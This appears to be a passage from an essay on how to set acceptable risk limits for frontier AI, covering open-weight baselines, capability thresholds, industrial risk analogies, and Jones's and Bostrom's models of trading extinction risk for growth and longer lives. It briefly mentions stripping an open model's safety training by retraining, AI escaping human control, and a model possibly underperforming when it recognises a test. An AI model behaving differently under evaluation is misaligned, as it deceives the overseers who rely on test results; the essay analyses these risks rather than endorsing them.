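The case for relative baselines is strongest when a dangerous ability is already available to everyone. Suppose a free *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, already helps 18% of novices complete the laboratory task. A company that withholds another model with the same 18% result prevents very little harm. It also denies the model to people who would use it for other things, such as hospitals that want to analyse records without sending them to an outside company, or speakers of a language that large developers neglect.

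Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They consider the added risk minimal when a model merely reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. They would require the most testing, including outside audits, for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well behind. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models and so has an interest in how much testing such models must undergo.

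An open model has to be compared with its safeguards removed, though, because people who download it can retrain it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. Suppose a new open model helps 10% of novices as released, but 18% once somebody has removed its safeguards. If a closed model helps 12% with its safeguards on, the open model looks 2 points safer as released but is 6 points more dangerous without its safeguards. If people can already download another model that helps 17% without safeguards, the new model adds 1 point.

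Most people lack the skill to retrain a large model, but this offers little protection because one capable team can strip an open model's safeguards and put the result online for everyone else. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model and to set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

A developer can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards, but nobody can recall an open one, so each open release permanently raises the post-AI baseline. The first open model with a new dangerous ability may add a great deal of risk, while the second and third add almost none. A relative rule therefore restricts the first developer more than later ones. This is a reasonable way to judge what each release changes, but a regulator who wants to limit total risk has to concentrate on the first release, because restricting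 later ones prevents much less.

"Already available" should therefore not include "available soon". If an open model with the same ability will probably appear in six months, delaying release still gives software firms six months to fix the flaws the model could find. Z.AI delayed the release of its GLM-5.3 model in this way. According to Tse and colleagues, it first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

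Sometimes a developer has to use a relative baseline. It can test whether its model helps novices more than the free one they can already download, but it can hardly estimate the absolute risk of a biological attack. If the free model at 18% was already too dangerous, withholding a model that matches it would do little good. Somebody would have to reduce the danger in other ways, such as requiring companies that make DNA to check what their customers order.

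## Whether large benefits can justify a risk of catastrophe

Trading some safety for other benefits works best when each harm is small and people can learn from it. If crane C injured more people than the port expected, the port would notice within a year or two, compensate the injured and bring back the old cranes. But nobody could repair the damage after an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people, or after the permanent loss of control over a powerful AI system.

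A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk of one is low. Suppose developers release 20 powerful models without a catastrophe. Even if each release had carried a 14% chance of one, there would still have been about a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 20. The record is even less useful for judging the risk of human extinction, because people can examine it only if extinction has not happened. Releasing a model in stages helps only if a dangerous model does some limited damage before it causes a catastrophe.

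Some risks may also have no baseline. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would usually count only the increase in risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. But an AI system that escapes human control is a new danger with no earlier rate to subtract, so its marginal risk equals its absolute risk.

### The case for a fixed limit

Koessler and colleagues want society to set the acceptable probability of a harm of a given size before anyone estimates the risk of a particular model. A company that has just spent a billion dollars on a model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable. Setting limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also show whether a company guards against one danger much more strictly than another. The company could choose the cheapest safeguards that kept it within the limit.

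The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, and a strict limit rewards companies for estimating low. Koessler and colleagues therefore want to use risk limits mainly to set *capability thresholds*, which state what a model must be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards. Suppose a government will accept an increase of 1 in 10,000 in the annual chance of a major biological attack. Analysts trace the ways a model could help an attacker, and estimate that the increase would exceed that limit once a model helped 30% of novices complete a particular laboratory task. The developer then tests whether its model reaches that 30% threshold, which is much easier to measure than the chance of an attack.

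The threshold is still only as reliable as the risk estimate behind it. Koessler and colleagues want thresholds to inform decisions for now, rather than determine them. That is sensible because the estimates are poor, but it means a company determined to deploy a system could do so even when the estimated risk exceeds the threshold.

A fixed limit on risk can take benefits into account. Koessler and colleagues would consider them when setting the limit, so a technology that might cure many diseases could have a looser limit. Once the limit was set, a developer could not claim an exception because its own model was especially useful.

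### Turning expected harm into a limit

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive common limits for all developers. For cyberattacks they took a benchmark of $1 billion from a Californian law on advanced AI, which covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. They then estimated the yearly harm from each kind of attack:

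*expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success*

They assume that, without AI, there would be 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords through emails and websites. If anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they assume there would be 16 million more attempts, of which 12% would succeed and cost $10,000 each, or $19.2 billion a year in total. Other kinds of attack bring the total to $67.9 billion. To get below the benchmark of $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut harmful use to less than about 1.5% of what it would be with public access.

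Anterola and colleagues say that most of these inputs are their own guesses. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, but the true figure could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Public access would exceed the benchmark across that range. But the calculation leaves out the use of AI to defend against attacks, which could prevent much of the harm.

A bigger problem is that the law's $1 billion limit applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total for mostly small crimes. About 73% of it comes from common attacks such as phishing and fraudulent emails. The most advanced attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, contribute only about $0.25 billion, which would be within the limit. The calculation therefore supports restricting access more strongly as a way to prevent ordinary crime than as a way to prevent a catastrophe.

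Their proposed trigger for stronger safeguards doesn't depend on these sums. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. Two models released in April 2026 had already done so, GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

Anterola and colleagues could not set a limit for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare that nobody can check an estimate against experience. An attacker would also have to complete several steps. If AI doubles the chance of success in planning but a laboratory step still works only once in 10,000 attempts, the overall chance of success remains tiny. They suggest that safeguards could eventually apply when experts estimate that a model doubles this overall chance, provided the gain comes from the hard practical steps. But doubling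 a chance of 1 in a million matters far less than doubling a chance of 1 in 100, so using this rule would still require an estimate of the absolute chance.

For AI that speeds up AI research, they set a limit on the pace of progress instead of on harm, at five times the earlier trend for three months. That adds (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months of progress beyond the trend, the same as a full year at double speed. The two figures therefore roughly reconcile the thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen separately.

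Anthropic's best result on a combined index of test scores rose by 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview came out in April 2026. That is about 44 points a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16 and within the limit. The measure is easy to check, but it covers only past progress, so a developer that crosses the limit already has a model that can speed up the next round of research.

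### How far nuclear and aviation limits carry over

Regulators of other dangerous industries already use fixed limits on risk, but these limits differ by a factor of up to 100,000. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A regulator who wanted to copy an existing limit for AI would therefore have to choose which industry and country to copy.

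Some rules are deliberately stricter about large accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident that kills 10 people may have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 a year. The limit is 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. If we extended this rule to the death of all 8 billion people, the limit would be about 1 in 60 sextillion a year. The formula is useless at that scale because no test could ever show that an AI system met the limit, but being especially careful about the largest accidents still seems right.

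The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is practical because engineers can test parts separately and fleets fly a great deal. At 50 million flight-hours a year, that rate means about one failure every 20 years. An AI model has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. It may hold a million conversations in an hour, and one of them could be enough to help an attacker. A limit on harm per year could miss delayed harm, because an attacker might spend three years building a weapon.

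American nuclear safety goals concern people within 1 mile or 50 miles of a plant, whereas an AI model can contribute to harm anywhere in the world. The risks from different developers also add up. If the world accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from AI and ten companies each create that much risk, the total is about 1 in 1,000. American regulators of rocket launches dealt with a similar problem by replacing separate limits for explosions, debris and toxic gas with a single limit for all three combined.

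Of the existing limits on risk, those on the risk to one person apply best to AI catastrophes. If an AI system has a 1% chance a year of killing everyone, each person has a 1% chance a year of being killed by it. That is 100 times the British ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, even without giving extra weight to the loss of humanity as a whole.

### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

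In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked when a risk that large might be worth taking. In his simplest model, advanced AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year but may also kill everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI. If people survive, they keep their higher living standards.

Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% a year. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an American consumes in a year. The expected loss of life from running the AI for one more year is therefore worth 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so it is worth continuing. But as people get richer, they value life more highly compared with further consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the loss is then also 10%.

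When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic utility), the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. This value reaches 10 when ln *c* = 4, so *c* is about 55. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%, so in this case society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich.

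If each doubling of *c* adds half as much well-being as the one before, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when *c* is 1.57, after only four and a half years.

| Well-being added by each doubling of consumption | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of running the AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last doubling | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
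| Half as much | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| A quarter as much | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the first year brings a loss of 12% and a gain of 10%, so society should not run the AI at all in any of the three cases. Jones describes both yearly risks as "completely made up". They are useful for showing how the trade-off works, but doubling the risk changes the best choice from running the AI for 40 years to not running it at all, so no one can use the model to decide what to do.

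The middle and bottom rows seem more realistic. A second house adds less to most people's lives than the first one did, and Jones himself finds the logarithmic case unappealing. In that case, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. In the middle case, infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better than it is now. To get it immediately, people should accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of extinction, and only half of that if the economy would otherwise keep growing by 2% a year, because ordinary growth would bring much of the same benefit. (The halving also depends on how heavily Jones discounts the future.)

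People who are poor today have more to gain from growth, so they might reasonably accept a larger risk than people in rich countries. No company or government can choose a level of risk that suits both.

### When AI also lengthens lives

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than higher consumption does, because most people value extra years of life far more than extra consumption. In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a single risk that people take when they start using the AI. In the middle case, with 10% growth, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI also halves the yearly death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, they should accept up to 29%.

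The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today and asks when they should want *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

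(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Bostrom calculates that developing superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of people alive today if the risk of it killing everyone is below about 97%. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, and compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have dangerous surgery.

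The 97% figure assumes that 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. For somebody who thinks they are worth only twice as much, the limit is 50%, which is still very high, so the argument doesn't depend on placing an extreme value on long life. It depends much more on the choice being between launching now and never launching. If launching later is also an option, the decision depends on how much safer the delay would make it.

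Bostrom therefore also models delaying the launch. Suppose superintelligence launched now would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, but in his model the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. The gain and the loss almost cancel, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay as about eight months, when the risk would be roughly 19%.

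That result depends on a death rate that is much too high for short delays. Bostrom gets an annual rate of 2.5% by dividing one death by 40 remaining years of life, which assumes that people of all ages are equally likely to die this year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. With that rate in the same formula, the best delay is about 11 years, and the risk at launch is about 6%. Aging would raise the death rate among people alive today and shorten the best delay somewhat, but it would still be much closer to ten years than to eight months.

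Delay could do even less harm. The model assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives, but new treatments would probably need trials and factories first. Bostrom also acknowledges that if less powerful AI produced effective treatments for ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence. Using specialised AI for medicine might give people many of the extra years of life at far less risk.

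His more practical advice is to develop the necessary capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, usually for a few months or years. Researchers would learn fastest during that pause because they could test the actual system. However, a company with a finished superintelligence and several rivals close behind would be under heavy pressure to skip it. Jones's original model does not include pauses. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, added the option of waiting to make AI safer, and a correction in August 2025 found that a pause was best in some cases.

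### Whether anyone knows the probabilities

All these calculations depend on the probability of catastrophe, about which experts disagree widely. Suppose half of the experts a government trusts put the risk at 0.1% and the other half at 20%. A government that can't tell which half is right should act as if the risk were about 10%, which is twice the acceptable risk in Jones's middle case if AI doesn't lengthen lives. It should therefore give weight to the higher estimates without treating them as certain.

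Uncertainty does make waiting more attractive if the government could learn who is right. If a year of tests would settle the question, it could go ahead if the system was safe and stop if it was dangerous. Bostrom finds the same in a version of his model with safety tests, where the best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures. But the tests he imagines can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In real tests, a model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Anterola and colleagues suspect this may explain why one of Anthropic's models appeared less helpful with biology than its predecessor.

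The benefits are as uncertain as the risks, but advocates of speed sometimes treat them with much less scepticism. Nobody has measured 10% yearly growth from AI or a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a lack of data is a good reason to reject an estimate of extinction risk, it is also a good reason to reject these figures.

### Whether future generations count

Bostrom's calculation leaves out people not yet born. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, and superintelligence would make each of those years twice as good. If waiting a century removed all the danger, humanity would lose 100 years' worth of today's well-being out of a possible 2 million. Launching now would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction were below 1 in 20,000. Bostrom recognised in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if future people count, and he says that the 2026 paper doesn't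 settle the best timing overall.

Some philosophers reply that people who never exist can't be harmed by not existing. But many who hold this view still care whether humanity continues, and extinction would also end projects that living people expect their descendants to carry on.

When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only higher consumption, because there is more to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow permanently faster, and the gain compounds over the whole future. If the number of births each year stayed the same and everyone lived twice as long, the acceptable risk would be at most 50%. Both figures hold only if society would never achieve the longer lives without taking the risk. If it could achieve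 them a century later by a safer route, the million-year calculation applies, and the acceptable risk is tiny.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone

The comparison with surgery fails most clearly on consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, but whoever launches a superintelligence puts eight billion people at risk, many of whom are young and healthy and some of whom have refused. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ, since those who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch. Even people with fairly few years left may not want one. Häggström, writing at 58 in *full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI in the present circumstances "abhorrent", partly because he fears it will kill him before he reaches 65.

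The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, would require much wider agreement. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. This puts the burden of proof on developers, but the statement sets no numerical limit on the risk. Scientists who agreed that the risk was below 1% might still disagree about whether that was safe.

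A ban also overrides the wishes of people who would prefer to take the risk. A woman of 80 who would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe for a chance to live another century will probably die before scientists agree that a launch is safe. But a ban would leave her with the prospects she already had, while a launch could take 70 years of life from a child who never agreed to it. That is a good reason to require more than the support of those who expect to gain, but not to require unanimity, since everyone would never agree.

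Enforcing a ban may be harder than agreeing on one. Bostrom warns that a ban could push research into secret military programmes, or let computing power build up until progress resumed very suddenly. These dangers are real, but they are mainly objections to a ban that some countries can evade. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk limits, because companies profit from risks that others bear. But a national regulator answers to only some of the people at risk, so ideally an international agreement would set the limit on extinction risk.

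Governments have their own reasons to accept too much risk. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, argue that talk of an AI arms race and of speculative existential dangers is weakening safety limits for military systems. They want AI models in weapons and critical infrastructure to meet the same demanding standards as other equipment there, and they object to AI companies deciding how much risk to life is acceptable.

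Their warning identifies a weakness in arguing from enormous stakes. Suppose an official claims that a new targeting system lowers the chance of losing a war by 0.1 percentage points, and that losing would cost 100 million lives. By that estimate, the system saves 100,000 lives in expectation, enough to outweigh almost any number of mistaken strikes. But nobody can check the 0.1-point estimate, and the same claim would justify the next system as well. A real military benefit may still deserve some weight, but a defence ministry that wants a looser limit should have to show what this system adds and why a version that meets the existing standard could not do the job in time.
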